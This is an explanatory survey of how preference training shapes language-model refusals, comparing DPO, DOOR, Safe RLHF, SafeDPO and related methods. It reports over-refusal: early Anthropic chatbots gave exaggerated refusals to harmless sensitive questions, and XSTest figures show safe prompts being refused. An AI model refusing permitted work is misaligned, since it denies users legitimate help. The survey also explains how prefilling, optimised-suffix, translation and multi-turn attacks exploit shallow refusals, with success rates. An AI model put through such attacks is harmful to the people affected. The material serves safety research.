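Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals in similar ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started the base model's answers with a refusal phrase. The base model has had no safety training, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Models learn from pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its visible effect by changing only the first few tokens.

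The mathematics of preference training leaves this shortcut open. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole harmful answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = \pi_\theta(\text{first token}\mid x)\times \pi_\theta(\text{the rest}\mid x,\ \text{first token}).$$

In the worked DPO example, training lowered the harmful answer's log-probability from −15 to −30. Suppose the first token originally accounted for −1 of the −15 and the rest for −14. Training could push the first token down to −16 and leave the rest at −14. The loss would be the same as if training had spread the drop across all the tokens, but once the first token was in place, the rest of the harmful answer would be as likely as before training.

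Qi and colleagues found signs that preference training teaches surface patterns in Llama 2 and Gemma. They compared the chat version of each model with its base version, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Attackers can exploit this by prefilling, which means supplying the opening of the answer themselves. The Llama chat model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when five tokens were supplied and 57.0% of the time when forty were.

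Reinforcement learning does not easily correct the fault, because the reward model scores only what the chatbot writes. Once the chatbot nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful openings after which it would go wrong, so it is almost never penalized for them. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, since people don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse.

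The team filled that gap with artificial examples. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing part of a harmful answer before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell to 2.8% with five tokens and 4.5% with forty. On the same 330 instructions, the success rate of an attack that appends an automatically optimised suffix to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, so they show that a model can learn to refuse partway through a harmful answer, but not whether preference pairs would teach it to do so.

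Shallow refusals may also be easy to lose. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model to summarise dialogues, a harmless task, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the first few tokens during the same training held the rate to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate barely changed with or without the penalty, so the danger varies by model. This experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, but in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that later preference tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals broadly as well.

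### How DPO can make a refusal less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two changes in log-probability, and a model can widen that gap without becoming more likely to refuse. The table adds a second possible outcome for the example pair, again with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Starting model | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | −20 | −12 | −25 |
| Harmful answer (rejected) | −15 | −30 | −43 |
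| Margin | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the second outcome, the log-probability of the refusal has fallen by 5 and that of the harmful answer by 28, so the margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 28) = 2.3$, the same as before. The DPO loss is therefore the same for both outcomes, although in the second the refusal is about 148 times less likely than it was at the start. The supervised fine-tuning loss would be 12 for the first outcome and 25 for the second.

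The lost probability has to go to other answers. Some may be refusals in different words, which do no harm. Others may be nonsense, or harmful answers that don't appear as rejected examples in the training data.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, traced the problem to the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. Write $m$ for the margin. Then a step on one pair follows

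$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket contains a push towards the refusal and a push away from the harmful answer, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both. This factor shrinks as the model learns a pair, so in safety training the push towards the refusal fades once the gap is wide, even if the refusal is still unlikely.

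The formula also includes only the two answers being compared, not the other answers the model could give. All answers depend on the same parameters, so a training step that makes a harmful answer less likely can make an unrelated answer more likely, and the refusal may lose probability to it. If the model could adjust each answer's score separately, raising the refusal's score and lowering the harmful answer's would always make the refusal more likely. Zhao and colleagues prove only that the refusal can lose probability in this way.

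Their measurements suggest that it happens. After DPO, the models gave the tokens of the safe training answers a lower average probability than the original models did. The team measured this where part of a harmful answer came before the refusal, a situation that shallow training neglects. The finding therefore doesn't show that DPO made refusals rarer in ordinary use. DPO also changed the models mainly over the first few tokens. That is more direct evidence against preference training than the comparison of Llama's chat and base versions, which reflects a mixture of training methods.

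### Splitting the loss in two

Their remedy, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), replaces the single gap with two separate goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta\big(y_w \mid x,\, y_l^{<k}\big) \;-\; \tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning that trains the model to refuse even after $y_l^{<k}$, the beginning of a harmful answer cut off at a random point. Qi and colleagues trained models in a similar way. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely than it was in the starting model, so that the model unlearns harmful content. A separate loss on harmless examples protects the model's general ability.

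With DOOR, lowering the probability of the harmful answer no longer substitutes for raising the probability of the refusal. If the unsafe beginning is left out of the worked pair, the loss is $12 + 4.0 = 16.0$ for the first outcome and $25 + 1.2 = 26.2$ for the second, so DOOR clearly favours the first, where the model became more likely to refuse.

The team trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives attack success rates for Llama, as judged by a language model. The supervised row shows results from training on refusals that follow unsafe beginnings, without the unlearning term. The W-DOOR variant puts extra weight on tokens that mark the turn to a refusal, such as "cannot".

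| Version of Llama 3 8B | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Supervised | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

DOOR beats DPO in every column, but its supervised part accounts for most of its advantage on prefilling. Unlearning made more difference to suffix attacks, where it cut the attack success rate from 14.3% to 9.3%. Neither part did much against multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over a conversation. DPO left Llama's multi-turn rate unchanged, and on Gemma it did better than DOOR, with 44.6% against 52.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no long conversations.

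### A different diagnosis of the same loss

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Beihang University, attributed the problem to overfitting. They suspected that a model understands one answer in a pair better than the other, then learns to favor or avoid that particular answer without learning why one is preferable.

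To measure how well a model grasps an answer, they used mutual information, which is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next tokens once it has seen the prompt:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y\mid x).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, averaged over the tokens. The score measures how strongly the prompt shapes the model's predictions. The team calls this "comprehension", which is a strong term for it. On 20,000 pairs from a public safety dataset, two models showed clear imbalances. The preferred answer usually had the higher score for unsafe requests, perhaps because cautious replies resemble one another, while the rejected answer usually had the higher score for safe requests.

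The team split the pairs at the median imbalance and ran standard DPO on each half. The more imbalanced half produced larger margins in training but less safe models. If that holds up, it is good evidence for the critics, because a model can then fit its preference data better and learn less from it. But the effect was small. For Mistral 7B, the balanced half gained 1.28 percentage points on StrongREJECT, a test of direct harmful requests, or four prompts out of about three hundred. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the gain was 4 points.

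Balanced DPO multiplies the two changes in log-probability by weights:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}.$$

The answer with the higher score gets the smaller weight, and $\alpha$, which the team set to 1.5, controls how much smaller. A scaling factor keeps the size of each training step the same as in DPO. The share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% for Qwen 2 7B, from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna 7B, and from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral. In the ablation on Qwen, the share reached only 85.3% with the weights alone, so most of Qwen's gain depended on using both the weights and the scaling factor.

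On a typical harmful request, Balanced DPO weakens the push towards refusal that DOOR was designed to sustain. If the refusal's score is twice the harmful answer's, the weights are about 0.52 for the refusal and 1.48 for the harmful answer. In the worked pair, the weighted margin is 2.6 for the first outcome and 3.9 for the second, so the loss favours the second, in which the refusal has become less likely than it was at the start. Both groups report safer models, but no experiment here compares the two methods on the same data. It seems that plain DPO can be improved and that researchers don't yet agree on what is wrong with it.

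In the Beihang results, plain DPO raised Mistral's share of safe answers from 47.1% to 70.3% on direct requests, but lowered it from 77.0% to 65.3% under an optimised-suffix attack. The suffix test drew on only 25 harmful requests, but a model that had learned what makes a request harmful should not have become easier to attack.

### Refusing without reasoning

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tried to test directly whether refusals depend on reasoning. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal signals of several chat models. From the earliest layers, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Distinguishing right from wrong answers to commonsense questions was much harder, and the probes did no better than chance in the first 11 layers.

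The team then ranked the attention heads in those 11 layers by how well their probes had done on the commonsense questions, and disabled the top tenth. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. If refusing a harmful request required the same reasoning as answering those questions, disabling the heads should have impaired both.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy, before and after | Safe answers, before and after |
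|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse harmful prompts without understanding why they are harmful, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The harmful requests were direct enough for a person to recognise at a glance, so it is unsurprising that the models still refused them after their multi-step reasoning was damaged. Disguised requests would have been a better test. The safety measure also favours damaged models, because a classifier that looks for harmful content will count a muddled answer as safe. The probes performed at chance in the layers where the team chose its heads, so it is doubtful that those heads are specific to reasoning.

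The proposed remedy has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 examples teaches the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, including why a request is harmful or safe. In the second, the model writes five responses to each adversarial prompt, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the two together. Pairs with a large enough difference in the overall score go into a modified DPO that has separate losses for the two parts:

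$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}.$$

The reasoning and the answer are each weighted by their share of the difference in harmfulness between the two responses. If the responses differ by 0.2 in their reasoning and 0.6 in their answers, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The weighting is meant to catch cases where sound reasoning leads to an unsafe answer, or the reverse. These cases made up about 15% of the failures after the first stage.

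The team tested four models on SORRY-Bench, which rewrites harmful requests in twenty ways, including changing the writing style, using persuasion, encoding the text and translating it. The table gives the average attack success rates. The plain DPO models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning without written reasoning.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised refusals | Supervised reasoning | Plain DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
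|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.4% | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Written reasoning helped the supervised models a great deal. Its value is less clear with preference training, because plain DPO brought both Llama 3 models down to 1% without it. The last two columns differ in training prompts as well as method. In a fairer comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, which used the same dataset for both losses, the weighted version still did better.

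Plain DPO left its largest gap in other languages. Llama 2 7B still gave unsafe answers to 26.4% of translated requests, compared with 5.8% of those in unusual writing styles, and Alignment-Weighted DPO cut the first figure to 4.1%. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern. The results for encoded requests also fit the theory, because a gap in safety training matters only where the model is able to comply. The untrained Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of encoded requests, presumably because so small a model can't decode them, whereas encoding had been an effective attack on GPT-4.

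Two further results complicate the claim that reasoning makes the refusals robust. Models built for general reasoning did much worse on the safety tests than the specially trained ones, so skill at reasoning is not enough. When Hu and colleagues induced their own trained model to skip the written reasoning, it stayed about as safe. They present this as a strength, and it is one for anyone deploying the model. But it also suggests that the model can refuse without working through its reasons, which was the original complaint about ordinary safety training.

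### One loss, or narrow data

Defenders of preference training accept many of these findings but attribute them to faults in one loss function or to narrow data. DOOR and Balanced DPO support the first explanation, since both improve on plain DPO by changing the loss. Balanced DPO is the clearer example because it still learns only from preference pairs, whereas much of DOOR's benefit comes from supervised fine-tuning.

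Shallow refusals do not seem to be inevitable with DPO either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version that introduces the training data in stages. Across 200 rejected answers, this version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO in all three models tested. The difference persisted well into the answers, between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models also resisted prefilling attacks better. The rejected answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the depth of the effect on unfamiliar material is less certain.

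*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes the problem to the preference pairs. It argues that in many safety datasets the preferred answer is a stock refusal that the model would rarely write on its own, and that DPO then reinforces this shortcut. It proposes choosing among answers sampled from the model instead, favouring those that are both informative and clearly safe over terse refusals. The plain DPO results on SORRY-Bench also support defenders of preference training, at least for the two Llama 3 models. A model that reacted only to familiar wording should have failed more often when the wording changed, though attacks of a kind absent from the training data are a harder test.

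Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the critics' view, that models have no grasp of harm at all. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless content increasingly clearly as an answer goes on. The signal is faint in the answer's ordinary text but strong when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn. A model can evidently keep writing harmful content even when its internal state distinguishes that content as harmful. If so, training has more to teach models about how to respond to harmful content than about how to recognise it.

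The defenders' reply is strongest on shallow refusals and gaps in coverage, which better losses and broader data can plausibly reduce. It is weaker on competing objectives. However good the preference pairs are, a developer who trains one model both to be helpful and to refuse must decide how much of one to give up for the other, and preference optimisation leaves that trade-off implicit in the data.

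## The case for treating safety as a constraint

An annotator who picks the better of two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the label doesn't record how. Researchers who favour a constraint don't want annotators to make this trade-off, so they ask them to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a stated limit.

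### What a single ranking loses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a stranger's home address, and the chatbot has three possible answers. The curt refusal only declines. The explained refusal also explains why private addresses are sensitive and suggests contacting the person through their employer. The harmful answer gives the address.

| Answer | Safe? | Rank for harmlessness | Rank for helpfulness |
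|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Curt refusal | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| The address | No | 3 | 1 |

A careful annotator who could give only one ranking would probably use the order in the table, ranking the explained refusal above the curt one and the curt refusal above the address. Both comparisons enter the training data as the same kind of pair, although a curt refusal is merely a poor answer and the address could get someone hurt. An annotator who reads "better" as "more useful" would put the address first, and the two annotators' labels would conflict even though neither had made a mistake.

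A single ranking also only compares answers with each other, so three harmful answers can produce the same training signal as three safe ones. This is how harmful answers could be marked as preferred in the data that the McGill and Mila team audited.

### Two judgements of every answer

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built *BeaverTails*, a dataset that keeps the judgements separate. They took the opening questions from public red-team conversations, including Ganguli and colleagues' collection, and had Alpaca 7B, a small open model, write several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers then labelled the answers in two stages.

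A worker first checks a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so a hostile question with a good refusal can count as safe. Next, a worker sees all the answers to a prompt with their safety labels and ranks them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe answers must rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness, but harm does not count in the helpfulness ranking.

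The larger release has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers were fairly consistent on the yes-or-no safety labels, agreeing on 81.68% of them, where chance agreement would be about 51%. Comparisons remained difficult even with the two qualities ranked separately, and agreement was much lower, at 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness.

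### A limit on average harm

The same university's Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used both kinds of judgement in training. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model $C$ on the harm comparisons and safety labels. If $y_a$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_b$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_a)-C(y_b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_a C(y_a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_b C(y_b)\big),$$

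where $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers. The others push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, which supplies the zero point that a plain ranking lacks.

Ideally, no answer would ever cost more than zero. Dai and colleagues judged that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le -d.$$

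The averages are taken over the training prompts and the chatbot's own answers. Raising $d$ makes the limit stricter. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

To train under this limit, the team used a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as a price on harm. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\big)\Big].$$

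In simplified form, each cycle of training has four steps:

1. The chatbot answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers for reward and cost.
2. The program computes the average cost plus $d$, which is positive if the chatbot has broken the limit.
3. It multiplies that number by a small step size and adds the result to $\lambda$. The price rises when the chatbot breaks the limit and falls when it has room to spare, though never below zero.
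4. Reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers with a high value of $R-\lambda C$.

The table applies this to the three answers with invented scores, a limit of zero and a step size of 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | $R-\lambda C$ at $\lambda=0.2$ | At $\lambda=0.6$ | At $\lambda=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | 1 | −2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Curt refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
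| The address | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

When the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.2, training favours giving out the address. If the batch's average cost is 0.8, it exceeds the limit and $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 to 0.6, where the explained refusal scores highest. The curt refusal never scores highest because it is less helpful than the explained one and no safer. If the average cost then falls to −0.4, $\lambda$ drops to 0.4 and the address scores highest again. Because $\lambda$ responds to the average cost across the batch, enough safe answers to other prompts can make training favour this harmful one.

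### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca 7B and ran the whole procedure three times. Prompts for the first round came mainly from public datasets. Before each later round, researchers attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model about 364 Elo points more helpful than the original, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 89% of comparisons between the two.

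These results are dated because developers have long since moved on from Alpaca, and three rounds of fresh data would probably have helped an ordinary method too. Two narrower comparisons are better evidence for treating safety as a constraint. When the team relabelled the first round's answers with a single overall preference, agreement between workers was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when those were labelled separately. Training on the single labels improved helpfulness but made the model much less safe than Safe RLHF did. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a related project, likewise found that training on separate labels with a Lagrange multiplier worked better than training on a single preference.

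The other comparison used a fixed weight on safety instead of one that changes during training. Dai and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100. Extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. A fixed weight can't fall once the model is safe enough, so training may keep increasing safety beyond what the developer asked for.

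### SafeDPO's single training stage

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adds the safety limit to DPO, but according to *BSO* (2026), its method still uses auxiliary reward and cost models to prepare its data. SafeDPO (Kim et al., ICLR 2026) removes those models and needs only preference pairs and a safety label for each answer.

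Their derivation goes back to the strict version of the problem, in which every unsafe answer is forbidden. They replace the ordinary reward with

$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if the answer is safe},\\ -\infty & \text{if it is unsafe}.\end{cases}$$

As in DPO, the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}$. Unsafe answers have $r_c(x,y)=-\infty$, and $e^{-\infty}=0$, so their probability is zero. The proof assumes that the starting model gives safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt, which seems reasonable because a refusal is always available.

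Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new reward justifies how SafeDPO swaps and discards pairs. A safe answer beats an unsafe one with probability $\sigma(\infty)=1$, whichever is more helpful, so SafeDPO swaps any pair whose label prefers the unsafe answer. It discards pairs of unsafe answers because the best model would give neither. The helpfulness label matters only when both answers are safe. For the address request, this gives the same ranking as the careful annotator's, with the explained refusal first and the address last. SafeDPO therefore still ends up with a single ranking, but it combines safety and helpfulness by a fixed rule.

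Kim and colleagues also add a safety margin $\mu$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]-\mu\big).$$

In the worked DPO example, training had reached a margin of 2.3 and a loss of 0.10. With $\mu=2$, the loss would still be 0.55, so the model would keep widening the margin. *BSO* describes adding $\mu$ as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues answer that $\mu$ leaves the best solution unchanged, and that SafeDPO was already very safe with $\mu=0$. Adding $\mu$ to ordinary DPO without relabelling the pairs did not produce comparable safety. A very large $\mu$ of 50 made the model less helpful.

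The guarantee applies to the ideal solution, which actual training does not reach. SafeDPO also inherits DPO's weakness that the loss can fall even as a refusal becomes less likely.

### How SafeDPO balances safety and helpfulness

Kim and colleagues used SafeDPO to train a language model on about 27,000 preference pairs from the Safe RLHF project. A cost model from that project rated about 97% of the trained model's test answers safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. The cost model's figure stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

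Five human annotators then compared answers to 100 of the test questions. The starting model, trained by supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF at 0.932 and 0.497. Some of the lost helpfulness is desirable, because many of these questions ask for help causing harm. However, GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, and Kim and colleagues suspect that an answer's safety raises GPT-4's rating of its helpfulness.

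XSTest shows the balance more clearly because it separates 250 safe prompts from 200 unsafe ones. The last column of the table is again the sum of the two error rates. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Method | Refuses safe prompts | Unsafe answers to unsafe prompts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 85.5% | 85.5 |
| DPO without pairs that prefer an unsafe answer | 0.4% | 73.5% | 73.9 |
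| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 18.5% | 22.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 15.5% | 18.7 |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 14.0% | 16.4 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 0% | 12.4 |

SACPO trains for helpfulness and then for safety. SafeDPO has the lowest total of unsafe answers and refused safe prompts, so by this measure it best separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more safe prompts. Whether that is better depends on how much damage the unsafe answers would do, and a developer whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous might prefer Safe RLHF.

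Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate harmlessness labels, while the choice of constraint affects how strict the model becomes. Ordinary DPO trained on those labels, with no constraint, came within six unsafe answers of Safe RLHF on the 200 unsafe prompts. Removing the pairs that preferred an unsafe answer reduced unsafe answers far less, presumably because it discarded the comparisons that teach a model to reject harmful answers.

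### A separate margin for each kind of harm

SafeDPO uses the same safety margin for every pair, whether it concerns fraud or child abuse. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that this can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in 13 equally large categories and to 30% in a fourteenth. Its overall rate is about 3%, which looks good unless someone checks each category. The problem is easier to miss in real data because categories differ in size. Several in BeaverTails each account for less than 6% of the unsafe examples.

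Cat-DPO sets a separate safety constraint for each category, with its own adaptive margin. The margin grows while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once the model improves. It works somewhat like a Lagrange multiplier for each category, so safe answers about fraud can't offset unsafe answers about privacy. If the margin enters the loss as it does in SafeDPO, pairs from a weak category keep a high loss for longer and continue to change the model after pairs from easier categories have stopped doing so.

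Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two language models against six other preference methods. It improved average helpfulness and harmlessness, reduced the variation in safety between categories, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst. Because average harmlessness rose, the gap probably narrowed at least partly because the worst categories improved, not only because the best got worse.

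The method depends on sensible categories. The categories in BeaverTails overlap, with a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech, so one unsafe answer could affect several margins. An unlisted harm gets no margin of its own, and a category broad enough to include both insults and death threats could still hide the most serious failures.

### Safe on average

The most direct objection to Safe RLHF is that a limit on average cost still allows individual answers to be harmful. Extreme caution on one prompt can offset harm on another, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe.

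They also tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$, so a very safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. When an answer is safe, RePO trains only for helpfulness, which should reduce the model's incentive to become increasingly cautious.

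Other researchers keep a limit on the whole model but make it more demanding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average limit with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Roughly, the trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This protects against rare but severely harmful answers, though only weakly if the reference model often produces them.

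A simpler option is to tighten the average limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines simulated navigation and locomotion, where a policy can stay within its average limit while a few runs far exceed it. On the two tasks with the most extreme violations, Lagrangian training with a stricter internal limit produced safe results without a collapse in performance. Safe RLHF allows the same adjustment through $d$, but results from simulated robots may not carry over to chatbots.

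### Wrong labels and missing attacks

A constraint limits only the harm that the labels or cost model can detect. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misjudged the safety of about 15% of test answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that such a model reacts to trigger words more than to meaning, and attributes this to training on comparisons. It proposes a cost model trained only on absolute safety labels, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. The diagnosis is doubtful because the Safe RLHF cost model already learned from safety labels as well as comparisons. When Dai and colleagues replaced its scores with those of a plain safety classifier, the chatbot's safety improved much less.

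SafeDPO has no cost model, but it treats every label as certain. Suppose each label is wrong 10% of the time, roughly the error rate implied by the agreement in BeaverTails if mistakes are independent. Among pairs where the more helpful answer is harmful and the other is safe, SafeDPO would correct 81% and discard 9%. In the remaining 10%, the harmful answer is labeled "safe" and stays preferred. *CompassDPO* (2026) partly guards against this by weakening DPO updates that conflict with the emerging preference for safe answers. It had a lower average attack success rate than other DPO methods on external tests.

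A constraint also cannot supply attacks that the training data lacks. BeaverTails uses only the opening question of each red-team conversation, and its prompts average fewer than 14 words. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations, and they address unfamiliar attacks by searching for new ones before each round. Their evaluation included prompts set aside from those same searches, so it provides little evidence about attacks the researchers never thought of. Kim and colleagues accept that their main dataset may not represent the variety of real use.

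If the cost model scores a harmful answer to a disguised request as harmless fiction, Safe RLHF will reward the chatbot for complying. The error also lowers the measured average cost, so $\lambda$ can fall, which reduces the penalty for harmful answers to other prompts too.

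## What kind of refusal the preferred answers teach

Even a perfect constraint only ensures that a safe answer ranks above a harmful one, so the developer still has to decide what the safe answer looks like. A model asked for a stranger's home address could refuse curtly or explain its refusal. Both answers are safe, and either could be the preferred one in a pair. The choice matters because the model learns to write the kind of answer that is consistently preferred.

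### What choosing the worse answer leaves out

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem early in their project at Anthropic. Many of their first chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, if a user expressed any displeasure, the chatbot would recommend therapy or other professional help.

The team concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They tested a 52-billion-parameter chatbot at intervals during training on prompts it had not seen, and compared the reward-model scores of its answers with those of the answers in the human comparison data. On red-team prompts, the chatbot's scores were near the top of the range, where the data contained few examples. Its scores on helpfulness prompts were ordinary, so it had much more room to improve there.

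A stock refusal is also easier to learn than a helpful answer, which has to be different for every question. The model only has to recognise that a request is harmful and reply "I can't answer that", which is probably enough to score very well on a red-team prompt.

The red-teamers picked the more harmful answer at each turn and continued from it, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Suppose one answer gives a stranger's full address and the other gives only the street. The red-teamer picks the full address, so the answer with the street becomes the preferred one. The next turn starts from a conversation in which the chatbot has already given out the address. After a few such turns, the pairs mostly compare bad answers with worse ones. A reward model can learn from them that the full address is worse than the street, but its score for a good refusal at that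 point in the conversation is a guess. Bai and colleagues say that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might be like.

They wanted a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. They called this a "hostage negotiator". If a user asked for someone's address, the chatbot might point out that an unexpected visit could frighten that person and suggest a letter instead.

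They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Exaggerated refusals score badly on those prompts, so giving them to every prompt reduced the chatbot's average reward more than before. But the chatbot could not learn a better way to answer harmful requests from the extra prompts, and the published samples still contained traces of exaggerated refusal. For a fuller solution, the team proposed having crowdworkers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

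### Engaged objections in Constitutional AI

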